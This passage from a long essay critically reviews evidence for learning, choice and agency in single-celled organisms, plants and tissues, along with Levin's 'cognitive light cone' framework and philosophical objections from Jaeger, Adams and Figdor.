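That seems too strong. Animals normally need repeated experience of food without the signal before they lose interest, whereas here one stir was enough. The stirring may have disturbed the cells too much for them to respond to anything, as James McConnell suggested when he compared them to a trained rat that someone has just shaken. But this would only make the stirring test uninformative, and the leftover bacteria would still be a possible explanation. A better test would be to dye the trained cells, mix them with untrained cells in the same fresh fluid, lower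 a clean wire, and have someone who doesn't know what the colours mean count the cells on it.

Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid published a better-controlled study of *Paramecium* in 1979. Their cells learned to make an escape response to a vibration that came with an electric shock, but did not learn when the vibrations and shocks came at unrelated times. This rules out sensitisation and makes it unlikely that the shocks had merely altered the water. According to Scientific American, the cells remembered for at least 24 hours, lost the response when the vibration kept coming without a shock, and could then relearn it. They also distinguished vibrations of 300 and 500 hertz. However, other attempts to condition single-celled swimmers with shock or heat failed, so this result still needs to be repeated independently.

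The most widely praised results come from amoebae. In an electric field, *Amoeba proteus* normally crawls towards the negative electrode. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019), De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues put a peptide that attracts amoebae at the positive electrode, so that the field and the peptide drew the cells in opposite directions. They analysed 615 trajectories. About 53 per cent of the cells went to the peptide. The experimenters then tested these cells in the field without the peptide, and 82 per cent still went to the positive side. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (2021), from largely the same group, reports 75, 82 and 79 per cent for three species.

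The study tested only the cells that had gone to the peptide, but these were probably not just unusual cells that always preferred the positive side. Even if every untested cell had gone back to the negative side, 43 per cent of all the cells (0.53 × 0.82) would have gone to the positive side. By contrast, untrained cells moved unequivocally towards the negative electrode, according to *Cell Motility and Cancer*, which summarises the steps of the study.

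The cells might also have kept going in the direction they had already taken, but Ben-Gurion University (2019) reports that the effect lasted up to 90 minutes, which seems long for that. A more serious possibility is that exposure to the peptide temporarily changes how the cell responds to the field, without the cell linking the two. The percentages don't rule this out, because every cell in the test had been exposed to both together. The right comparison would be cells exposed to the peptide and the field at separate times. In The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*, Ken Cheng, who was not involved in the study, calls the 2021 study probably the best evidence of learning in single cells, because the amoebae went against their natural tendency. But an after-effect of the peptide could also reverse a tendency.

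Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reports on a 2026 experiment on *Stentor* by Samuel Gershman and colleagues. They gave cells a weak tap, which rarely made them contract, followed a second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over the first ten pairs, the cells began to contract more often at the weak tap, and then this response gradually faded.

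The rise and fall might reflect a learned link that habituation later hid, or strong taps might temporarily make a cell respond more to any tap. The shape of the curve does not show which explanation is right, because animals often show the same rise and fall in response to a single repeated stimulus. The decisive comparison is with cells that receive equally many weak and strong taps at unrelated times, but Refractor's account does not cover this comparison.

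### Peas and the problem of replication

Pea seedlings grow towards light. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) grew seedlings in Y-shaped mazes with fans and lights at the top of the two arms. For three days, a breeze came before the light, from either the same arm or the opposite one. They then ran only the fans as the seedlings were reaching the fork. The fans influenced which arm the trained seedlings grew into but had no effect on untrained ones. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that the plants had learned to associate the breeze with the light.

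Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the procedure with more plants and blind scoring and did not find the effect. Gagliano and colleagues replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Markel compared the two set-ups and argued that their differences could not explain the failure to replicate.

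The simplest explanation of the original result is chance in a small sample, perhaps helped by the experimenters' expectations. Nobody has excluded this, so there is currently little reason to believe that peas learn by association. *Debunking a myth* cites a review by Adelman of earlier attempts to condition plants, most of them from the 1960s. Only some succeeded, and nobody had replicated any of the successes.

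*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) suggests that disputes about plant intelligence concern interpretation more than evidence. That is true of the electrical signals that plants send when insects wound them. Nobody doubts that these signals exist, but people disagree about whether to call them cognitive. There are similar doubts about using the words "learning" and "memory" for cells. The disagreement about peas, however, is over whether the effect exists.

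Conditioning can be hard to reproduce even in animals with nervous systems. The light-and-shock training of flatworms was famous in the 1950s and 1960s. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) describes experiments that used both the historical method and newer stimuli chosen to suit the worms' senses. In one test with 18 worms of the species used historically, the response to the signal did not increase over five blocks of training. A failure with one method is a good reason to distrust old successes that rest on one laboratory's work, but it does not prove that an organism cannot learn.

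Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021), in *Where Association Ends*, review associative learning in invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms. They observe that much recent work on the simplest organisms starts from the assumption that these organisms sense and process information. Researchers who assume this may accept evidence of learning too early, just as Gelber's critics may have dismissed it too early because they assumed the opposite. Gershman and colleagues give an example of premature dismissal. When two experimenters failed to reproduce Herbert Spencer Jennings's observations of another *Stentor* species, most experts accepted the negative result, even though the experimenters had used the wrong species.

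### Conditioning in simulated gene networks

If single cells do learn, something inside them must store what they learn. One candidate is the network through which genes turn one another on and off. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2013) modelled such a network using switches that stay in either of two states until something flips them. The model could store several associations between a harmful condition, such as heat, and a harmless signal. The number of associations grew with the square root of the number of switches, so a cell with four times as many switches could store twice as many associations. A population of identical cells could store far more than one cell, even if the cells did not communicate.

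In 2025 Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin applied Pavlov's conditioning procedure to published models of real gene networks. They chose one gene that raises the activity of a response gene and another that does not, stimulated the two together, and later stimulated only the second. In some networks, stimulating the second gene alone then activated the response gene, because the joint stimulation had moved the network into a different stable pattern of activity. They also reported that training tended to increase a measure of how far the network acted as a whole rather than as a collection of parts.

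The first gene alone might move a network into the new pattern, which would be sensitisation. Modellers can easily check this by restarting the same network from the same state and omitting the pairing. The choice of genes is a bigger concern. A network of 30 genes allows 24,360 ways to assign the three roles (30 × 29 × 28), so it is not very surprising if some of them work. A more useful test is whether a larger share of them work than in randomly wired networks of the same size.

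Training changes the activity of the genes in these simulated networks but not the wiring. By Kagan and colleagues' standard, this is memory under a fixed rule, which they do not think is enough for agency. The models show that a cell could associate two events without neurons or new connections, but not that any cell does so.

Experiments on living bacteria have so far addressed a simpler kind of memory. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* (2026) reports that bacteria store memories of past conditions across generations and adapt their behaviour. A dividing cell passes proteins to its daughters, so this kind of memory can exist without the cell learning to associate two events.

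### Two meanings of "decision"

Biologists often say that a cell decides when it changes state. *A dynamical perspective*, for example, uses "decision making" for the steps by which a cell in an embryo becomes one cell type rather than another. Such a switch may depend on a signal passing a threshold, or on chance, and the cell need not compare anything. In a stronger sense, an organism decides when what it does depends on how good each option is relative to the others. Experimenters have to vary the options to show this.

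In observations published in 1906, Jennings repeatedly irritated individual cells of *Stentor roeseli*. A cell first did nothing, then bent away, then changed the beating of the tiny hairs that draw water towards its mouth, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Jennings ruled out fatigue and regarded the sequence as elementary learning, because the same stimulus came to produce a different response.

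In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena repeated the work with the correct species, using tiny plastic beads as the irritant. They found that cells varied a good deal but tended to bend away or change the beating of their hairs before contracting, and to contract before letting go. Once a cell had started contracting, whether it contracted again or let go was about as predictable as a coin toss. In Williams's *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, the cell biologist Wallace Marshall says that a cell can have several possible responses and "then choose among them in a defined order".

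The order of the responses is now well established, and it makes sense because the early responses interrupt feeding less than the later ones. But a cell could produce this order without comparing its options if irritation built up inside it and triggered each response at a higher threshold than the last. Nobody has ruled out this mechanism, which would be a decision in the sense of a switch. To test for a choice, experimenters could, for instance, put more food in the water, so that the cell would lose more by leaving, and see whether it stayed longer under the same irritation.

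The best-known evidence for choice is a slime mould maze experiment that Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues reported in 2000. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* describes how the slime mould filled a maze that had oat flakes at two exits, then withdrew from the dead ends and detours until only the shortest connection remained. Later models explain this well with a local rule in which tubes that carry more flow grow thicker and the others shrink. More liquid flows along a shorter route, so the shortest tube remains. The slime mould does find the shortest path, but the experiment does not show that it weighs one good against another.

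Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman came closer to showing that. Light harms slime moulds, so feeding in the light is risky. When two foods were equally rich, their slime moulds preferred the one in the dark, but they accepted a lit food if it was sufficiently richer. When slime moulds had to pick the richest of several similar foods, those that settled quickly tended to make poorer choices, a trade-off between speed and accuracy that psychologists also find in people.

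Latty and Beekman found that adding a poorer third food could change which of two other foods a slime mould favoured. A sceptic can still say that food pulls the slime mould's edges outwards, light pushes them back, and the stronger influence wins, but the strength of each food's pull would then have to depend on what else was available. This dependence might arise because the slime mould shares a limited amount of living material among the foods. That would explain how the slime mould chooses, and would not give a reason to deny that it chooses.

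These experiments also bear on Okasha's idea of a rational agent, which is one that chooses consistently in the economist's sense. Latty and Beekman's slime moulds ranked their foods in a consistent order. Adding an extra option changed their preferences, which breaks another of the economist's rules, but people break that rule too. Okasha's tendency to reserve choice for creatures with nervous systems therefore looks too restrictive, at least for slime moulds. For *Stentor*, the evidence supports only a switch between behaviours.

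| Organism | Capacity claimed | Strength of evidence | Simplest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stentor coeruleus* | Habituation, with faster relearning | Strong | Fatigue or incomplete recovery, both very unlikely |
| *Stentor coeruleus* | Associating a weak tap with a strong one | Suggestive | Sensitisation, which unpaired taps would test |
| *Stentor roeseli* | Choosing among escape responses | Strong for their order, weak for choice | Rising irritation that passes a series of thresholds, not excluded |
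| *Paramecium* | Associating a wire with food | Weak | Bacteria left in the fluid, not excluded |
| *Paramecium* | Associating a tone with a shock | Moderate, needs independent repetition | Sensitisation, excluded by unrelated tones and shocks |
| Amoebae | Associating an electric field with food | Moderate, mostly from one group | After-effect of the peptide, not excluded by the main results |
| Slime mould | Habituation to quinine or caffeine | Strong for the change in behaviour, moderate for learning | Absorbed repellent, only partly excluded |
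| Slime mould | Finding the shortest path | Strong | Local growth of tubes, which probably explains it |
| Slime mould | Choosing between food and safety | Fairly strong | Separate pushes and pulls, which fit the third-option result poorly |
| *Mimosa* | Habituation to being dropped | Moderate | Shaking is a stronger stimulus, not excluded |
| Pea | Associating a breeze with light | Weak, with a failed replication | Chance or experimenters' expectations, not excluded |
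| Simulated gene networks | Associating two stimuli | Strong in models, untested in living cells | Lucky choice of genes, which comparison with random networks would test |

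## The cognitive light cone and the size of an agent's goals

A slime mould choosing between two foods is responding to things a few centimetres away, while a person choosing a pension is considering events decades ahead. Barandiaran and colleagues noted in 2009 that agency extends through space and time on a scale that differs between agents. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, compares agents by this scale. He uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the region of space and time that contains the goals a system can pursue.

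### Drawing the boundary

Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, places each system at the centre of a diagram. The vertical axis is time, with remembered events below the present and anticipated events above. The horizontal axis compresses the three dimensions of space into one. The boundary marks the most distant events that the system can measure, model and try to affect.

The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains everything that could have affected a given event or that the event could still affect. Light travels at the same speed for every observer, so physical light cones all have the same shape. Levin's cones differ between systems and can grow or shrink within a lifetime.

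| System | Memory | Anticipation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick | Very little | Very little | Right next to its body |
| Dog | Considerable | Less than two weeks | Less than several miles |
| Human | About 100 years | Decades | Often quite distant, sometimes planetary or beyond |

These figures are illustrations. Levin says that nobody can get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks, but he offers no experimental evidence for this, and he leaves plotting the behaviour of real organisms to future work.

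The 2019 definition also left some doubt about what the distances measure. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, explains that they measure the size of the goals a system can represent and work towards, not how far it can sense. An astronomer, for example, can photograph a remote galaxy without hoping to affect it. The boundary can also change within a day. Someone who wants to lose weight may lock the refrigerator at night and hide the keys, because at midnight they will care more about a snack than about their health next year.

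In their 2009 definition of agency, Barandiaran and colleagues first identify an individual and then ask what is good or bad for it. Levin instead starts with a goal and defines the individual as whatever set of parts works together to reach it. An ant colony, an ant, its organs and its cells can then each have their own cone. This helps when the edge of a body is a poor guide to what counts as an individual, but it risks being circular. Researchers have to disturb a colony to find out its goals, and to do that they need some idea of where it ends. In practice, they can start with a guess about the colony's boundary and revise it.

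### How cells could come to share a goal

Levin thinks large goals grew out of homeostasis, in which a negative feedback loop keeps some quantity close to a target value, or set point. The simplest loop responds only to present conditions at the surface of one cell.

Extra chemical steps between sensing and acting delay the response, and this delay preserves a trace of what happened earlier. A bacterium uses such a trace to climb a sugar gradient.

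Connections between cells extend the loop in space. Gap junctions are channels that join the insides of neighbouring cells and let ions and small molecules through. A signal from outside normally reaches a receptor on the cell's surface, so the cell can process it as external. A signal that comes through a gap junction has nothing to show where it came from. If an injury raises the calcium level in one cell and the rise spreads to the next, the second cell carries a trace of an injury it never had. Levin calls this a kind of false memory for that cell but a true one for the tissue. Once many cells share such traces, they respond to the same events and correct the same errors. They can then have a set point for something much larger than any one cell, such as the length of a limb.

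Voltage is well suited to this job because many of the channels that change a cell's voltage also respond to it, so a group of cells can settle into one of several electrical states without any change in their genes. The cells must share only partially, because sharing everything would make them too alike to do different jobs.

### Tissues that correct their own shape

The evidence that tissues have such large goals comes mostly from development and regeneration. If a salamander loses part of a limb, the limb regrows from wherever it was cut and stops growing when it is complete. Levin's group produced tadpoles with eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places. Most still turned into largely normal frogs, because the organs moved along unusual paths, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped once they had formed a frog's face. In newts, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a kidney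 tubule in cross-section. If experimenters make the cells enormous, a single cell bends round on itself to form a similar tubule.

These tissues show persistence and plasticity, the behavioural marks of goal-directedness, but this does not show whether they store a target. Experiments on planarian flatworms, which can regenerate from fragments, bear on that question. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) describes worms in which a drug had altered the pattern of voltage across the body. The worms still had one head and looked normal, but when researchers cut them, the middle piece grew a head at each end. It went on producing two-headed worms in later rounds of cutting, although its genes had not changed. The voltage pattern therefore predicted what the cells would build after an injury, and did not simply reflect the body they already had.

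Levin regards the pattern as a memory of the target shape. One could also call it a switch with two positions, each of which starts a different programme of growth. The switch explains the first two-headed worm just as well as a memory does, but it explains the tadpoles less well, because their organs reach the right places by routes that normal tadpoles never use.

### Cancer as a shrinking boundary

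Cancer matters to Levin's theory because it might show an agent's boundary shrinking. Healthy cells help maintain a body for up to a century, far longer than many of them live. Cancer-causing genes and chemicals can make cells close their gap junctions, which cuts them off from signals from the rest of the tissue. Levin argues that the self these cells serve then shrinks to a single cell, so their goals shrink to that cell's survival and multiplication, without the cells becoming any more selfish. Their time horizon shrinks too, since they may kill the body they depend on within a year or so.

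If this is right, disrupting communication between cells should be able to cause cancer without damaging DNA, and restoring it should be able to prevent cancer even where harmful genes are present. Experiments on tadpoles gave results of both kinds. The inside of a resting cell is electrically negative compared with the outside. When researchers reduced this voltage difference, or depolarised the cells, in certain cells of genetically normal tadpoles, normal pigment cells became invasive, as in melanoma. In tadpoles given human genes that usually produce tumours, increasing the difference, or hyperpolarising cells, could stop the tumours from forming. The idea also fits an older finding that plastic barriers between cells can cause tumours but powder made from the same plastic does not, which suggests that the separation matters more than the chemistry of the plastic.

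The tadpole results show that voltage can influence cancer independently of mutations, but they are weaker evidence that the cells' goals have shrunk. A voltage change might alter a chemical signal that makes pigment cells multiply, and we could describe the whole sequence without mentioning goals. The pigment cells also changed together, with either all or none turning cancerous in any one tadpole. Levin presents this as a group decision, but it is awkward for the theory because we would not expect cells that had dropped out of the group to act in unison. Perhaps the cells switch together and separate afterwards, which could be tested by recording the connections between them throughout the change.

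A second experiment could test whether isolation or voltage is the cause. If isolation is the cause, reopening the gap junctions should return the cells to normal even if their voltage stays abnormal.

### Persuadability

The light cone measures the size of a system's goals, but not how to influence them. Levin's 2022 framework, published as *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, adds a scale for this called persuadability and marks four points along it. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its parts. Adjusting the set point is enough to change the behavior of a simple homeostatic system such as a thermostat. Animals respond to rewards and training, and people may change their plans and even their values in response to an argument.

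Levin holds that only experiments can settle where a system belongs on the scale. We can train a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, but we are far from able to produce the same result by controlling its neurons one by one. By contrast, supposing that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold doesn't help us predict what it will do. The two-headed flatworms suggest that regenerating tissue belongs at least as high on the scale as a thermostat, because a temporary change in voltage redirects its growth. Levin also predicted that tissues could learn to build particular structures in response to rewards, but this was still untested in 2022.

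The size of a system's goals does not determine how persuadable it is. A fanatic may work for an outcome centuries away and ignore every argument against it. Persuadability also depends on who is persuading, since an argument in Finnish will not persuade someone who speaks only Portuguese.

### Dimensions that need not grow together

In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), Levin and the cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo treat the two-axis diagram as an approximation. Besides distance, memory and anticipation, their cone has dimensions for the complexity of an agent's goals, the variety of ways it can reach them, the structure of the problems it faces, and the range of others it cares for. These dimensions are related but can vary separately. A honey bee, for example, can navigate over a fairly large area but has a limited reach in time.

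This is more realistic, but it means that a cone no longer has a single size. A bee's goals may extend over kilometres but only a short time, while a salamander's limb tissue pursues a goal a few centimetres long for weeks. We cannot say which cone is larger without deciding how to weigh distance against time. Pezzulo and Levin still suggest that, as a first approximation, a more extended cone means a greater ability to solve difficult problems. That comparison is clear only when one cone lies wholly inside the other. Some of the new dimensions also measure something other than goals, such as the variety of means, which is closer to plasticity.

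### Search efficiency in an amoeba

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a single number for how efficiently a system reaches a goal, whatever the goal's size. They compare the organism with an imaginary one that moves at random among the same possible states:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the average time or energy the random search uses, and τ_agent is the average the organism uses. A K of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each increase of 1 makes its advantage ten times larger. To calculate K, researchers have to specify the possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, what counts as success and how far ahead the system looks.

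Their first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. They consider a journey of 100 micrometres, about ten times the cell's length. To estimate how long a random search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin divide the square of the distance by a measure of how fast a wandering cell spreads out, 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. This gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that the directed journey takes about 100 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times as efficient as a random search, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

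The figure of 100 seconds looks too low. Chis-Ciure and Levin also report that the cell pushes out a pseudopod, a temporary foot about 3 micrometres long, roughly every 15 seconds. If each pseudopod carries the cell forward by its full length, the journey takes about 500 seconds. The advantage is then only 30- to 40-fold, and K is about 1.5 or 1.6. However, their formula estimates how long a random walker takes to get 100 micrometres away in any direction. Finding a particular patch of food would take longer, which would increase the advantage.

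K also depends on the length of the journey. The time a random search takes grows with the square of the distance, while the time a directed journey takes grows in proportion to the distance. Over 1,000 micrometres, an amoeba that steered equally well would have ten times the advantage, and its K would be higher by 1. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K corrects for the difficulty of the task, but here it rises with distance even though the amoeba steers no better.

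### Search efficiency in a flatworm

Their second example is a flatworm that adapts to barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. In a barium solution, about 83 per cent of the worms lost their heads within three days. By day 37 they had grown new heads that tolerated barium. Flatworms do not encounter barium in the wild, so their tolerance is unlikely to be an evolved response to barium itself. The tolerance is not a lasting genetic change either, because the worms lost it after 30 days in fresh water.

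The new heads differed from normal ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these, which can be chosen in about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. The worms took 37 days, so they were about 10²¹ times as efficient as this search, which gives a K of about 21.

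Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a conservative estimate, but nearly all of it comes from the supposition that ten genes must change. The same calculation with other numbers gives very different results:

| Genes that must change | Time to try every combination | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 45 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | About 112 years | 3 |
| 5 | About 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | About 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |

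With two genes the worm does hardly better than chance. The experiments do not show which row is right. Blocking one type of ion channel, TRPM, removes the tolerance, so the channel is necessary, but other changes may be necessary too. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, a random search would be about a million times faster and K would fall by about 6.

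A further problem is that the worm may not be searching at all. Levin suggests that its cells may respond to barium as they would to familiar causes of over-excitation. In that case the worm is reusing a response that natural selection shaped, and K counts its ancestors' search over many generations as its own.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as reliable as the model of random search behind it. They see its main benefit as making researchers state their assumptions, and it succeeds at this, since anyone can change an assumption and see how the result changes. But K does not yet justify ranking the flatworm above the amoeba.

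### Causal reach and concern

Chis-Ciure and Levin also estimate how far ahead each organism looks. For the amoeba they use the time cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across the cell, about 0.3 seconds. For the flatworm they use one phase of the stem cells' division cycle, about six hours, and they describe the difference as an expansion in predictive depth. But these figures measure delays, which also occur in systems that do not look ahead, such as a glacier that may take decades to respond to a change in snowfall.

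The same confusion can affect the light cone. It is supposed to enclose what a system tries to affect, but it is easier to measure what influences the system and what the system influences. In 2019 Levin suggested that the further away the causes of an outcome are in space and time, the more useful it is to treat the outcome as a choice. The course of a river depends on rain and rock movements over millions of years, yet we gain nothing by treating its bends as choices. Effects can also be misleading. Photosynthetic bacteria changed the whole planet by adding oxygen to the atmosphere more than two billion years ago, but no bacterium was trying to do so.

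Levin can reply that only events regulated by a system's own feedback loops belong inside its cone. Researchers could test whether a distant outcome belongs there by changing it, keeping present signals the same, and giving the organism time to learn. Some squirrels could spend several winters with plenty of food and others with little. If both groups buried the same number of nuts each autumn, their behaviour would prepare them for winter, but having enough food in winter would not be one of their goals.

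Even when a system regulates something, the size of the goal depends on how we describe it. Each cell in a salamander's limb may only be responding to its neighbours until their signals balance. On that description, the goals are no bigger than a few cells, and the limb is a by-product. Levin's answer is that the parts of any agent, including the neurons of a person making a decision, look like mere mechanism up close, and that the larger description is justified if it lets researchers predict or control something they otherwise could not. This answer works well for the number of heads a flatworm grows, which researchers can change by altering its voltage pattern. For other tissues, researchers still have to show that the larger description helps.

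Goal size is partly relative to the observer, as Levin accepts. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat statements about a system's cognition as claims about which ways of interacting with it work. Such claims are not arbitrary, because a method can fail, but they do not answer Hans Jonas's question of what a system is apart from anyone's interest in it. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all qualify if an observer only has to identify a preferred state, even though the standards that govern them have different origins.

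### Jaeger's critique

Johannes Jaeger, a systems biologist and philosopher, also focuses on where goals come from. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that a cell is a true agent because it has to make itself and so sets its own goals, whereas an algorithm does neither. More recently, in The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*, he argues that living things must continually regenerate themselves and judge what matters for staying alive, and that neuroscience should base its concept of agency on this. If Jaeger is right, a thermostat's set point would still be someone else's goal however far it reached in space and time.

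In 2024 Jaeger criticised Levin's framework in a blog post called "Why TAME is lame". According to the philosopher Matthew Segall's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (Footnotes2Plato, 2024), Jaeger argues in the post that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. Segall disagrees with Jaeger's view that Levin's experiments presuppose a particular metaphysics.

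Segall, who is sympathetic to Levin, replies that the results so far justify further tests of the bioelectric hypothesis. Segall also reports that Levin attributes mind to a system only where doing so helps make experimental predictions. Levin likewise writes in his 2022 paper that researchers can explore its hypotheses about bioelectricity without accepting its wider claims about minds. This seems right for the flatworm experiments, which would be just as informative to someone who thought only animals with brains have goals.

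Levin argues against a sharp line between organisms and machines by pointing to hybrids. Engineers can connect living brain cells to robotic parts in any proportion, and no percentage of living cells marks the point at which real goals begin. This is a strong argument against defining agents by what they are made of, but Jaeger's criterion is whether a system makes itself. A hybrid might make itself only in part, and that would be a reason to accept degrees of self-production, which differ from degrees of goal size.

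Levin also argues, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, that the right description depends on the task, so an orthopaedic surgeon should treat the body as a mechanical machine but a psychotherapist should not. This is sensible advice about choosing tools, but a patient's goals are the same size whoever is treating them. Levin could say that a system's cone depends on the most effective way of dealing with it overall, which for a person includes rational argument. The surgeon and the therapist could then both discover the size of the patient's goals, and the remaining disagreement with Jaeger would be about whether a goal that someone else has built into a system can be its own.

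## Whether graded agency includes too much

Levin and Jaeger disagree about whether a thermostat's set point could be its own goal, but Levin's scale includes the thermostat either way. Critics think a concept of agency that covers such simple systems is too broad. Its defenders often appeal to the idea that mind is continuous with life, but that idea commits them to less than it may seem.

### What life–mind continuity implies

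In 1994 Godfrey-Smith distinguished three claims:

- **Weak continuity:** only living things have minds, although some living things have none.
- **Strong continuity:** life and mind share a basic pattern of organisation, and the pattern in minds is a richer version of the one found in all living things.
- **Methodological continuity:** to understand the mind, we have to study what it does within a whole living system.

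None of these implies that bacteria have minds. That requires the further claim that wherever there is life there is mind. Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis inspired this claim, and the philosopher Evan Thompson defends it in *Mind in Life* (2007). Michael Wheeler points out that Thompson's first statement of the view amounts to strong continuity. But Thompson thinks the continuity also covers experience, so some of the concepts we need to describe human experience apply to life itself. He calls this deep continuity. Others in the same tradition don't go this far. Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo, for example, hold that cognition requires a nervous system.

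Oest argues in *Life–Mind Continuity* that strong continuity does not imply weak continuity either. If the pattern that life and mind share is control by feedback, anything with a mind would need feedback but would not have to be alive, because many lifeless devices use feedback too. If the pattern is complete self-production, anything with a mind would be alive. Godfrey-Smith originally wrote that a thinking thing must have "a lot of what it takes to be alive", which is not the same as being alive. He later explained that he had meant the version that restricts minds to living things.

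One can believe in strong continuity while denying that bacteria are agents, or in weak continuity while denying that any thermostat could have a mind. The objection that graded agency includes too much applies to a different step, which is equating agency with regulation.

### The over-inclusion argument

The charge can be set out as follows:

1. A system has some agency if it regulates itself to any degree.
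2. Cells, gene networks and thermostats regulate themselves to some degree.
3. So cells, gene networks and thermostats have some agency.
4. If even these have agency, the concept excludes almost nothing.
5. A concept that excludes almost nothing explains little.
6. So this concept of agency explains little.

Barandiaran and colleagues reject premise 1, because they also require a system to produce itself and to modulate its interactions by its own standards. Jaeger could reject premise 2 for the thermostat, which regulates a room's temperature but does nothing to maintain itself. Levin rejects premise 4, because treating a thermos flask as an agent does not help predict what it will do. Babcock and McShea reject premise 5 and accept that agency is nearly everywhere, though they think a falling rock has almost none. DiFrisco and Gawne, who reserve agency for human beings, can accept the whole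 argument and conclude that biologists should drop the broad concept.

Premise 5 is false as it stands. Every stone, cat and planet has mass, but mass explains a great deal because objects have different amounts of it, and these amounts predict how they will move. A property that nearly everything has can still be useful if we can measure it. This condition is hard for agency to meet. Babcock and McShea offer depth of nesting only as a rough guide, and nobody has yet used it to predict how an organism will cope with new circumstances. Until someone does, the argument has some force against accounts that put agency almost everywhere.

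### Adams on equivocation and error

The philosopher Fred Adams objects that research on cognition in simple organisms counts too much as cognition. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, reconstructs the argument from Adams's 2018 article "Cognition Wars". Biologists who write about learning, memory and decisions in plants and bacteria have found that these organisms use information to adjust their behaviour to changing conditions. Adams thinks that psychologists mean something else by these words, so the biologists are equivocating. He considers the words harmless only as figures of speech. According to Ortin, in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition*, Adams compares plants to garage doors.

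According to Chis-Ciure and Levin's summary, Adams holds that real cognition requires representations that are about something, present it in one way rather than another, and can be wrong. Adams illustrates the second feature with a room that is getting warmer. Anyone who senses the warming also senses that the air molecules are moving faster on average, because these are the same event. But someone can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules.

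*E. coli* shows why it is hard to establish that a cell can make an error. It swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise. This is a mistake if the cell's internal state means "food", but not if it means "this kind of molecule", because its receptors respond to molecules of a certain shape and those molecules are present. A follower of Adams can say that nothing in the cell settles which it means. Lee's *What is cognitive about plant cognition* describes a related objection, that plants do not compute with representations whose content is their own. The content of a mark on a thermostat's dial, for example, comes from the manufacturer, who calibrated it to mean 20 degrees.

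The charge of equivocation is fair for only some words. Experimenters define habituation the same way for *Stentor* as for an animal and use the same controls, so the word keeps its meaning. But "decision" often changes meaning, because biologists also use it for a cell that switches state without comparing options.

Even if Adams is right about cognition, bacteria could still be agents. Walsh says that bacteria have a low degree of agency, because they have a small repertoire of responses, but no cognition, because they do not reason or hold beliefs. The 2009 definition of agency does not mention representations.

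Sims replies that Adams's standard is too high even for cognition. Adams bases it on what cognitive scientists study, but they also study how a baseball player catches a high ball by running so that the ball keeps a steady position in view. The player needs no concepts to do this. Adams could say that such research is not about cognition, but would then need another basis for the standard. Sims's reply counters the appeal to scientific practice, but it does not show how a cell's internal state could be wrong.

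### Figdor on evolutionary history

Carrie Figdor objects that biologists apply mental words to simple organisms without saying what would make an ability in one species the same as an ability in another. She does not assume that these uses are mere metaphors. In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Figdor (2022) borrows an answer from comparative biology, the concept of a character. A character is a trait that persists through lines of descent, whatever form or use it has in a particular species. A person's upper left canine and a narwhal's tusk are the same character, a canine tooth, although they look different and do different jobs. Camera-like eyes in mammals and compound eyes in flies are different characters, although the same gene, *Pax-6*, plays a key role in the development of both.

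Figdor draws two principles from this. One is that characters and species have separate evolutionary histories, so there is no reason to expect the boundaries of an ability to match those of a species. This counts against assuming that cognition must be uniquely human. The other is that a character is distinct from the particular forms it takes in individual organisms, so similarity is not a reliable sign that two organisms have the same character. This counts against drawing strong conclusions from the fact that slime moulds and rats both habituate.

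In *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, Figdor (2024) applies the approach to the praying mantis, which judges depth by comparing what its two eyes see. People do this too, but the ability evolved separately in insects and primates. If we scored both species for depth perception, we would miss these separate origins. Similarly, a single scale of agency running from bacteria to people may combine unrelated abilities. Such a scale also recalls the old *scala naturae*, which ranked species by how close they came to divine perfection.

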